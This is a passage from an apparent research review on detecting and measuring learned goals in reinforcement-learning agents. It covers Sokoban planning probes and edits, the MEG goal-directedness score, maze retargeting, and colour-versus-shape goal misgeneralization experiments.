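Studies of agents that play Sokoban go further than the maze work, because they test the same internal representations with both probes and interventions. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Each level in these studies has four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playable area. The agents use a network with a memory, which runs through its three layers three times before every move. The network has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure, so if it plans, it learned to do so from rewards.

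Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such an agent represents its own future moves. They gave every square on the board two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either label could be "never". Because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, the researchers let it finish each level and then worked backwards to assign them.

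They trained linear probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probe predicted a square's label from only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. It did far better than a probe given the square's raw contents. Adding the eight neighbouring positions barely improved it, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square at the matching position. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate over the extra rounds of computation, as expected if the agent was still working on its plans.

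The researchers then tried to change the plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter option. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

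| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path: probe's patterns | Random patterns | Box takes the long route: probe's patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns did surprisingly well on the agent's path, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path makes the agent avoid it. Their results also varied widely. At layer 3, the five random sets averaged 27.8% on this path with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have worked in well over half the levels. A researcher who tried a single random pattern could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the probes.

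An edit that makes an agent play better is stronger evidence than one that makes it take a worse route, because damage alone can worsen the route. So Bush and colleagues also designed 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target is tempting, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible. The agent solved none of these levels when it had no time to wait first, but most of them when it did. Adding a pattern representing a planned step into the corridor let it solve levels without waiting, which an edit that merely confused the agent would be very unlikely to do.

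*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports on an agent with the same design, which other researchers had trained separately and for eight times as long. Its researchers found the plan without a probe, by examining all 96 channels in the agent's memory by hand. They labelled 59 of them "path channels". For example, a high value at one square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box to the right from there. Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later moves.

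To test the labels, the researchers removed what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their values from the current view of the board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the number of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random, and the number still fell by 41.3%.

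They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They tried this at 10,000 moments of play, and compared the results with edits based on earlier probes:

| What the researchers edited | Agent took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Both of these | 88.1% |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5% |
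| Probe for agent movements | 20.7% |
| Channels that pass on the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |

The probes did worse because they gave weight both to channels that contain the plan and to channels that only correlate with it. This hardly affects prediction, but it means that part of an edit along the probe's pattern falls on channels that don't control the move. The figure for the agent's own movements was lower because the channels for those movements matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers counted every moment.

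The highest scores in the table are the least informative about goals. They come from the channels that pass on the next action just before the output, where an edit will change the action in almost any network. To find the reasons behind an action, a researcher has to look earlier in the network, where edits tend to work less reliably.

### A goal, a plan or both?

These experiments provide strong evidence of a plan. The activations encode a sequence of moves, predict it many steps ahead, and change what the agent does when researchers edit them. But an agent can change its plan and keep its goal, just as a driver can take a different road to the same town. When Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent take the long route, they counted an attempt as successful only if the agent still solved the level. The successful edits therefore changed the plan but left in place whatever makes the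 agent push boxes onto targets.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and presents the agent as a mesa-optimiser, with detailed evidence of search. Pieces of path grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Where a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which lets another path take over. Where two routes compete for the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes remained active.

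The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, so shorter solutions scored higher. But the strength of a path's activations doesn't reflect its length. Shorter paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. They call the activations a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the reward. The preference for short routes could also be just a result of how quickly paths grow, rather than part of any objective the network represents.

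The target-based definition fits the agent better because eight of the channels mainly represent the positions of targets, boxes and the agent, and the plans start partly from the targets. The most direct test would be a version of the maze experiment in which researchers copy in the target channels from a level with the targets elsewhere and see whether the agent pushes boxes to those false positions. The interventions described above change routes and next moves rather than the represented target positions.

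The Sokoban agent also never has to choose between rival goals, as the maze agent did between the cheese and the corner. Its training reward always came from putting boxes on targets. These studies therefore provide more evidence than the maze work about how a network pursues a target, but less about which target it has learned to pursue.

### How probes and edits mislead

A probe can compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the network. In the later maze study, a probe at the layer with the cheese channels accounted for 98% of the variation in the distance between mouse and cheese, but it used 10,000 activations. At a later layer, a single activation was informative about the distance. The network may not have computed the distance until the later layer, and the earlier probe may have worked it out from separate information about the mouse and the cheese. The warning signs are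 that accuracy depends on a large probe, or that a probe on the raw image does just as well.

However, the comparison with the raw image can be too easy. Bush and colleagues' smallest baseline probe received only one square of the board, while each position in the agent's memory already contained information from other squares. An untrained network also mixes information between squares, so comparing against a probe trained on one would be a harder test. They did train new probes on copies of the agent saved during training, and found that plans became readable early, around when the agent began to benefit from waiting. If the probes were computing the plans themselves instead of reading them from the agent's memory, they should have performed about as well before the agent had learned anything.

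An edit can also push activations outside their normal range. Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their edits and found that weak ones had too little effect and strong ones worked less well. Editing more squares helped when the edit was weak and hurt when it was strong. They concluded that the strong edits had put the network into states it never normally enters. In the other Sokoban agent, replacing the main memory signal with its average value left the agent unable to solve a single level. This shows that the agent needs its memory, but doesn't show what any part of the memory is for. If a random edit of the same size has the same effect as the intended one, the intended edit has probably just damaged the network.

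Copying in activations from a real maze reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. After resampling, eleven of the maze network's channels may indicate that the cheese is on the left while some of the other 117 still respond to it on the right. Each value is normal on its own, but the network has never processed them in this combination.

Backup circuits can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real effect. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese whenever the total signal from two groups of channels is above 2, and each group supplies 3. Removing either group leaves a signal of 3, so the mouse still turns, but removing both leaves 0 and it doesn't turn. A researcher who removed one group at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

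The maze network shows signs of such backups. Setting channel 55 to zero had only a subtle effect, and Mini and colleagues found that placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than editing all eleven channels to represent cheese there. They inferred that the network has other, undiscovered cheese-seeking mechanisms. Comparing an edit with the equivalent change to the image is a good way to detect such mechanisms. Researchers can also remove suspected parts both individually and together.

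An edit can also seem to have no effect because it was made at the wrong layer. In the corridor levels, Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's planned path were highly successful at layer 2. Edits to the box's route did no better than random edits at that layer, but worked much better at layer 3.

Finally, researchers who pick channels by eye may unintentionally choose the most influential ones. The maze team suspected they had done this, so they compared channel 55 with channel 52, which they chose at random. Resampling channel 55 changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.31% when the cheese was in a different place and 0.18% when it was in the same place. For channel 52, both figures were 0.06%. Channel 55 was more influential in both cases, which supports their suspicion.

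Dividing one figure by the other helps separate general influence from dependence on the cheese. The ratio is about 1.7 for channel 55 and 1.0 for channel 52. For the eleven cheese channels together it is about 1.4, compared with 0.9 for the eleven random channels. The cheese channels still stand out, but less than they do in raw effects.

Researchers who select channels by eye can also miss some whose connection with the target isn't visible. The Sokoban researchers labelled their channels by hand as well, but they then checked the labels by testing how well each channel predicted the agent's later moves. An automatic version of this check found similar channels in four other networks they had trained from different random starts. For the maze network, researchers could score all 128 channels by how closely their highest values follow the cheese, fix a cut-off, and then run the resampling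 test on mazes not used for the selection.

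## Measuring strength

An experiment can show that certain activations affect behaviour without showing how strong the goal is. "Strong" can mean that the goal explains most of what the network does, that editing the goal's internal representation changes behaviour a lot, or that the network follows the goal when another goal favours a different action. A goal can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. For example, a cheese goal might explain every move the mouse makes in mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner, even if the mouse heads for the corner at every decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

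### How well a goal explains behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse knows which side the cheese is on and makes a single move. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1.

To measure how well "the mouse wants cheese" predicts the move, we first need to know what it predicts. A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, so the measure allows for every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that achieves it. For example, a mouse could get an average of 0.6 by moving towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, or by always reaching cheese on the left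 and reaching it 60% of the time on the right. The 80% policy goes into the set of predictions because it is more random. The other policy is left out because it assumes that the mouse is better on the left, which the hypothesis doesn't justify.

For a single decision like this one, every policy in the set has the form

P(move towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

The number β measures how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, the probability that it moves toward the cheese approaches 1. A negative β means that the mouse avoids cheese.

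The score is then

MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(action) − ln(1/k)],

where k is the number of available actions and E is an average over the situations the mouse meets and the actions it takes. If the mouse makes several decisions, the score adds up the terms for all of them. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

The second term, ln(1/k), sets the zero point by subtracting the score of a random guess. Since β = 0 gives that guess, the best β can't do worse, and the score can't fall below zero. A mouse that always takes the one best action is perfectly predictable for very large β, so it scores ln k per decision. With two actions, that is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

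Now take a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives this move a probability of 80%, which requires β = ln 2. The score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues get the same figure. They label the best model "0.8", although under their definition the label should be its average utility, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but this doesn't affect the result.

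A mouse that goes for the cheese four times out of five scores 0.19 out of 0.69, which is easier to interpret as an amount of evidence. Ten independent choices by this mouse would typically favour "it wants cheese" over "it moves at random" by about 7 to 1, because e^1.93 ≈ 7. Ten choices by a mouse that never misses would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

Being predictable isn't enough for a high score. A mouse that always turns left is easy to predict, but it reaches the cheese only half the time. The best model of it as a cheese-seeker has β = 0, so its score for cheese is zero.

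Searching over β, as MacDermott and colleagues do, also means that the units of utility don't matter. If β were fixed at 1, doubling all the utilities would make a mouse that always reaches the cheese look more goal-directed, raising its average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018. Under their definition, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. Reversing the utilities also leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching it. To fix this, they suggest making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random.

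### Longer runs and unknown goals

Over several steps, a move can be good because of where it leads. To calculate MEG for a longer run, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Start with a guess for β.
2. Work backwards from the last step. Value each action by the utility it brings plus a "soft maximum" of the values available at the next step. The larger β is, the closer the soft maximum comes to the best of those values.
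3. Turn the values into action probabilities, using β as before.
4. Compare the average utility of the real policy with that of the model. If the real policy does better, raise β. If it does worse, lower β. Repeat from step 2 until the two match.

For the 80% mouse, the real average is 0.6. A model with β = 0 averages 0, so adjusting β by the full difference raises it to 0.6. That model averages 0.54, so the next adjustment raises β to 0.66. Further adjustments move β towards ln 2, or about 0.69. The procedure can't stop at a lower peak, because predictive accuracy as a function of β has only one.

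When researchers don't know the utility function, they can search for it. They specify what it may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and look for the utility function and the β that together predict behaviour best. For a yes-or-no outcome, there are only three meaningfully different utility functions: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or both are equally good. For richer outcomes, MacDermott and colleagues use a small neural network as the utility function. The search may then miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound.

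They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one square up. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on cliff squares and −1 on all other squares.

In one experiment, the agent chose at random on a fraction ε of its moves and took the best action on the rest. With ε = 0.1, it scored 2.4 nats for the real reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. With ε = 0.5, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9, and with ε = 0.9 both were below 0.1.

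In another, the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward mostly fell as the goal became easier to reach, because more policies do well at an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The right-hand column stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the real reward does. The highest-scoring utility function can therefore describe a narrower goal than the one training rewarded.

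In the top row, the search did worse than the real reward, even though its neural network should have been able to represent that reward. The search must not have found the best answer.

The score also depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the measure assumes. An optimal agent scored 37.8 with a single goal square, but an agent that acted at random on only a tenth of its moves scored 2.4. The likely reason is that MEG assumes mistakes are rarer when they lose more utility, while this agent was as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else. Its falls lowered its average utility so much that only a small β could match it, and a small β predicts mistakes everywhere. The "agents and devices" test of Orseau and colleagues assumes a constant rate of mistakes, so it would probably have rated the same agent more favourably.

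### Applying the score to the maze mouse

Nobody appears to have calculated MEG for the maze network, but we can estimate it. At decision squares, the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes. If we treat each maze as a single two-way choice, MEG is roughly 0.09 nats, or 14% of the maximum.

A low average like this can hide a strong goal that is active only in some circumstances. Suppose the mouse took the cheese in 95% of the mazes where the cheese was near and 47.8% of those where it was far, with equal numbers of each. The overall figure would still be 71.4% and the score 0.09, but the score for the near mazes alone would be 0.49. Researchers should therefore calculate the score separately for the circumstances in which they claim the goal is active.

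The two-way choice also makes seeking the cheese the same as avoiding the corner, if every run that misses the cheese counts as a run for the corner. The unsigned measure gives both goals a score of 0.09, although the mouse chose the corner less than a third of the time. With the suggested correction, the corner goal scores −0.09. The two goals are not exact opposites over whole routes, so a full calculation could give each its own score.

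MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a means never has a lower MEG score than the end it serves if the agent's choices affect the end only through that means. If the mouse can relieve its hunger only by reaching the cheese, its score for reaching cheese will be at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. A safety researcher can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for a distant outcome, but can't tell from MEG which of the two the mouse ultimately wants.

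They acknowledge several other limits. Researchers have to be able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of past behaviour aren't enough. The calculation may also be too slow for large environments. The result depends on what the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the actions themselves, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because a wish to do exactly that explains it perfectly. A language model's score for the text it writes would therefore mean little. The score applies only to the situations in which researchers measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and so spend their time in different places.

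MacDermott and colleagues hoped to take a network's internals into account by using utility functions that depend on its hidden activations. No later study seems to have done this.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on some awkward cases, including a mouse in a grid without cheese. They conclude from this example that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as pursuing anything it cannot influence.

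MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards a utility it can't affect. If nothing the system does changes the utility, every policy achieves the same average utility. The set of predictions then contains only the most random policy with that average, which is the uniform one. This prediction is the same as the random guess, so the difference between their scores is zero.

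A stone said to want cheese scores zero for the same reason. If we model the stone as having only one action, staying put, the maximum possible score is also zero, because ln 1 = 0.

The third case replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the utility depends only on ending up in the hole, both moves have equal value, so every β predicts 50% and the score is zero. This calculation doesn't need the theorem, which Rajcic and Søgaard think may not apply here, depending on what it means to affect a utility. Read literally, the theorem requires that no causal path lead from the mouse's choice to the utility, and someone could draw such a path because the choice determines the mouse's route.

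The answer changes if the utility also depends on time. Suppose the hole swallows the mouse after three steps if it goes left and after five if it goes right. A mouse that always goes left could then get the maximum score for "reach the hole quickly". Researchers can't use the measure to decide whether speed belongs in the goal. On this point, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on how the researcher models the situation. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

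Researchers should report the highest attainable score alongside the measured score, because in a grid without cheese the highest attainable score is also zero. The test could not have detected a goal in such a grid, but if the highest attainable score was 0.69, a score of zero means that the test could have detected a goal and did not.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about other agents is harder to answer. They imagine two mice that smell the same cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. If the mice compete, one might move away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other would have to guess whether it was bluffing or just had a poor sense of smell. Methods for analysing such games exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible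 decisions. Researchers can avoid the loop by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment. The score then describes the other mouse's behaviour against that particular opponent and might change against a different one. This problem doesn't arise for the maze network, which has no opponents.

MEG also doesn't distinguish motivation from ability. Suppose one mouse always knows where the cheese is but tries to fetch it only 80% of the time. Another always tries to fetch it but misjudges which side it is on 20% of the time. Both score 0.19. To tell them apart, researchers would first have to measure the second mouse's sense of smell. A method for language models similarly estimates their abilities in separate tests.

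### How far an edit moves the mouse

Researchers measure the strength of a goal's internal part by changing it and observing how behaviour changes. Mini and colleagues chose a target square in a maze, edited the activations to represent cheese there, and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to that square. They removed the real cheese first, so the mouse's tendency to head for the top right could still counteract the false signal, but other cheese could not.

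The raw probability of a walk would make distant squares look resistant just because they are distant. If the mouse takes each correct step with probability 0.9, it has a 66% chance of walking straight to a square 4 steps away but only a 12% chance for one 20 steps away. Mini and colleagues therefore use the *normalised path probability*, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path:

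(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

In this case, it is 0.9 for both squares.

On a four-step path, the mouse might take the correct action with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Their product is 0.324, so the mouse has about a one-in-three chance of taking all four correct actions. Their geometric mean is the fourth root of that product, 0.75. If the mouse nearly always took the wrong turn at the last junction, the probabilities might instead be 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05. Their arithmetic mean is 0.755, close to the first path's 0.775, but their geometric mean is only 0.47.

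On long paths, though, the geometric mean can stay high even when the mouse is likely to take a wrong turn. If the probability of following the path is 0.99 at nineteen steps and 0.05 at one, the geometric mean is 0.85, but the mouse completes the path directly only 4% of the time. Anyone using this measure to judge whether a goal can be redirected should also report the lowest probability on each path.

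A mouse that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2 for every square, so the baseline is 0.2 rather than zero. The measure also counts only direct walks, so it excludes routes where the mouse takes one step the wrong way, turns round and still arrives.

### Edits compared with real cheese

Mini and colleagues tried two main edits. One set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, and the other set one activation in each of the eleven cheese channels to 1.0. They repeated each edit with each free square as the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average normalised path probability was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all eleven channels. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

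Editing ten more channels therefore added only 0.048. This is consistent with the channels carrying much the same information, so that a strong signal in one has most of the effect of signals in all eleven. Edit size can't fully explain the advantage of eleven channels, because they still did better when the team enlarged the single-channel edit.

To say how much of the cheese signal the channels carry, we need two reference points: the average without any edit and the average with real cheese on the target. The share is

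(edited − unedited) / (real cheese − unedited).

Mini and colleagues compare these conditions mainly through heatmaps. If, for illustration, the averages were 0.55 without an edit and 0.80 with real cheese, editing channel 55 would produce 39% of the increase that real cheese produces, and editing all eleven channels would produce 58%. Channel 55's average of 0.647 is hard to interpret without these reference points, because the mouse already walks towards some of the targets without an edit.

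Circuits the team suspects it missed could explain the gap between the edits and real cheese, but some of the gap may arise because the edits poorly copied the signal in the right channels. When cheese is present, channel 55 has negative values around the positive ones, and the eleven channels may not all respond equally strongly. Raising a single activation in each channel doesn't reproduce this pattern.

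A more exact edit could separate these explanations. Researchers could run the network on the same maze with cheese on the target and the mouse on the same square, then copy the eleven channels' activations into the run without cheese. Those channels would then hold exactly the values that real cheese produces. If the gap disappeared, the crude edit had caused it. If the gap remained, some of the information must pass through the other 117 channels. Copying all 128 channels would close the gap, because everything that later layers receive from the image passes through this layer.

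The team adjusted the sizes of the edits to redirect the mouse as successfully as possible, so 0.647 and 0.695 measure what an edit can achieve rather than how strongly the mouse responds to the signal that real cheese normally produces. To measure that response, researchers could increase the edit gradually and record the size at which it has the same effect as real cheese.

### Why some squares resist

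The edits worked best for squares on or near the route from the start to the top-right corner. In the team's graph for the seven most effective channels, the normalised path probability averages about 0.9 for squares on the route, falls below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, and then levels off at around 0.2. That final level is no better than a mouse choosing at random, but it is better than the unedited mouse, which tends to walk away from such squares. On average, the edit raised the probability at every distance.

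This resistance probably has several causes. To reach a square far from its usual route, the mouse has to leave that route and keep following the false signal at any further junctions. The mouse also never earned a reward in training for going to the bottom right, and even real cheese attracts it less there.

Retargeting the mouse to a square can therefore fail because the edit didn't work or because the goal is weak there. Moving real cheese to the same square helps distinguish the two. If real cheese also fails to attract the mouse, the goal is weak at that distance, and a better edit of the cheese's position wouldn't help. Larger mazes contain more squares where the goal is weak, and retargeting became less successful as the mazes grew, so it is misleading to compare an average from 13 × 13 mazes with one from mazes of another size.

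### How long a detour the cheese is worth

Rajcic and Søgaard ask how badly a mouse has to want cheese before we can say that it wants it. There may be no correct threshold, but researchers could measure how much the mouse will give up for the cheese. They could lengthen the path to the cheese until the mouse was equally likely to choose the cheese or the corner. Repeating this with the corner at different distances would give a trade-off curve showing the longest detour the mouse will accept at each distance.

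Suppose the mouse chooses the cheese 90% of the time when the cheese is 4 steps from the decision square, and 70% of the time when it is 8 steps away. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), these are 2.20 and 0.85, a fall of about 0.34 per step. If the decline continues at this rate, the log-odds reach zero at about 10.5 steps, where the mouse is indifferent. At 12 steps, it should choose the cheese 38% of the time. If it doesn't, the decline isn't a straight line, and the researchers need to test more distances to draw the curve.

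A simple model, in which the mouse has a single objective and discounts both targets for distance, predicts that this curve has a slope of 1. Moving the corner one step further away should make the mouse accept exactly one more step to the cheese. If the mouse accepts up to 8 steps more for the cheese than for the corner and discounts by 5% per step, the cheese is worth 0.95^(−8), or about 1.5 times as much as the corner. A different slope would count against this model, but the curve would still show how many extra steps the mouse accepts for the cheese at each distance to the corner.

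In the mazes, researchers can add bends to the path to the cheese without moving the cheese, which changes the walking distance but not the straight-line distance. They can read the action probabilities at the decision square directly instead of estimating them from many runs. As a control, they should also lengthen a dead end with no cheese in it, since the mouse might avoid winding passages regardless of the cheese. In some mazes, the mouse may still prefer the cheese even when the path is as long as the grid allows. The researchers can then report only a lower limit on the distance at which it would stop preferring the cheese.

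Varying the reward is harder, because researchers can do this for a trained network only if its input shows what each target is worth. The maze network's input doesn't include points, so they can't offer it cheese worth half as much. They could train new networks with different rewards, but each would have a different goal. Comparing them would show how strongly reward shapes a goal, not how much one network will give up for its goal.

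No published study appears to have traced a trade-off curve like this for a trained network that moves through an environment. Brown and Young give each object one score, which ranks goals within an agent but doesn't show how many steps the agent would take to reach each one. Mini and colleagues come closest. They compare two mazes with the same straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner. In the maze with the longer walk to the cheese, the mouse was far less likely to head for it. Repeating this comparison with walks of several different lengths would produce a curve.

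The team also ran regressions on thousands of mazes, though without varying one distance at a time. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two distances reduced it by less than one percentage point. How strongly the cheese attracts the mouse therefore seems to depend heavily on where the cheese is, as well as on how far the mouse has to walk. The team warns against relying on the exact size of the coefficients, so the regression can't be used to calculate exactly how many steps the mouse will walk for the cheese.

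On its own, the distance from the decision square to the corner predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". This is puzzling because, if the corner's pull faded with distance, the mouse should have taken the cheese more often when the corner was far away. An earlier regression by the team, which also took other distances into account, found an effect in that direction, but they said they did not understand it. A trade-off curve could help, because it would vary the corner's distance while keeping everything about the cheese the same.

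Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on 13 networks that differed in where the cheese could appear in training, with about 550 mazes for each. In all 13, a longer walk to the cheese and a greater distance between cheese and corner made the mouse less likely to choose the cheese. The effect of the cheese's straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent; it was absent in three networks and reversed in one. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares was less likely to choose cheese far from the corner.

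### When the measures disagree

The three measures have different units and respond differently to ability:

| | MEG | Normalised path probability after an edit | Trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Nats, added up over decisions | Probability per step, from 0 to 1 | Steps or reward given up |
| Effect of poor ability | Lowers the score as if the goal were weak | Lowers the result for every target | Partly cancels out if both targets need the same skills |
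| Comparing networks | Possible with the same mazes and the same utility functions | Needs each network's results with real cheese and without an edit | Possible in the same mazes |
| Access needed | Action probabilities or recorded runs, and a way to run other policies | Activations | Control over the environment |

A goal can look strong by its MEG score but weak by the effect of editing the network, or the reverse. A mouse with backup circuits may seek cheese almost perfectly and get a high MEG score, even though editing one circuit hardly changes its behaviour. If researchers instead push an activation far beyond its usual range, the mouse may follow the false signal reliably even though real cheese rarely moves it, so the edit makes a weak goal look strong.

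MEG and the trade-off curve can also give different results. Suppose two mice are both indifferent when the cheese is 10 steps away. One takes the cheese 95% of the time at 6 steps and 5% of the time at 14. The other takes it 60% of the time at 6 steps and 40% at 14. Both value the cheese at 10 steps, but the first mouse is much more consistent. If the utility function subtracts the steps walked from the cheese's value of 10 steps, MEG is 0.49 nats per choice for the first mouse and 0.02 for the second. If the utility function includes only the cheese, MEG is zero for both, because each mouse takes the cheese exactly half the time over the two distances.

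## Measuring specificity

Every measure of strength starts from a target that somebody has already named. A high score for "reach the cheese" doesn't show that cheese is what attracts the mouse, because a mouse that heads for anything yellow could get the same score. To describe a goal more exactly, researchers need to know three things:

- **Target:** whether the mouse seeks this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything yellow.
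- **Circumstances:** when the goal affects behaviour and when it doesn't.
- **Effect:** what else changes when someone edits the goal's internal part.

A goal can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. For example, a mouse might chase anything yellow, but only from a few squares away.

### Which target?

Rajcic and Søgaard's granularity objection is that experiments can't determine how finely to describe a goal. They treat a goal as a list of conditions, p₁ to pₙ, so a slightly narrower goal has one more condition, pₙ₊₁. If the extra condition held in every test so far, both goals fit the data equally well.

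For a particular network, though, many of these narrower goals are impossible. The maze network chooses each move from the current image alone. If someone swapped the cheese for an identical piece between two steps, the image would be the same, and so would the action probabilities. The network therefore can't have the goal of reaching one particular piece of cheese rather than an identical one. Researchers only need to test conditions that change the image. There are still a great many, but they can start with the most plausible, such as colour and shape.

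The obvious method is to change one property at a time. The table shows invented results for three mice, as the percentage of mazes in which each mouse reaches the object:

| Object in the maze | Mouse that follows colour | Mouse that needs colour and shape | Mouse that accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, cheese-shaped | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Yellow, square | 68% | 17% | 68% |
| Grey, cheese-shaped | 17% | 17% | 68% |
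| Grey, square | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The last row is above zero because a mouse sometimes runs into an object on its way elsewhere. The right-hand column shows the weakness of changing only one property at a time. Removing the colour or the shape alone makes almost no difference, so a researcher without the fourth row would conclude that neither mattered.

No published experiment appears to have varied the cheese's appearance for the maze network. In the closest test, by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Because the agent had to choose between matching colour and matching shape, the test can show that colour outweighs shape but not that shape is irrelevant.

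### Colour against shape

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found a problem with that result. The program shrinks each picture of the maze from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If the agent always took the gem when it couldn't see the line, an overall rate of 89% would mean it took the gem in about 78% of the mazes where it could see the line.

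The researchers therefore built simpler mazes, 5 × 5 with no dead ends and both objects always visible in the image. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on 1,000 mazes. Trained agents needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the researchers could tell a change of preference from a loss of ability. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing one object 80% of the time as a full preference.

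Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line. The same training seemed to produce a preference for colour in one test and for shape in the other.

The likely explanation is that the image stores colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue. An agent could learn to find the yellow line using only the green grid. This agent can't see a red line against a black background, so it takes the yellow gem and appears to care about colour. A green line and a yellow gem look equally bright to it, so it can distinguish them only by shape, and it appears to care about shape. "Anything bright in the green grid, preferably a line" describes this agent better than "yellow things" or "lines".

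Further tests on black backgrounds partly support this. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. If the explanation is right, the agents that preferred the green line should be the same ones that preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They generally were, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. One exception preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained agents on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, and expected no ambiguity. When they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, and the researchers could not say why.

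Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Because such rare exceptions can occur, researchers who want to generalise about a target would have to repeat their tests after retraining the network.

### Means, ends and what a goal is about

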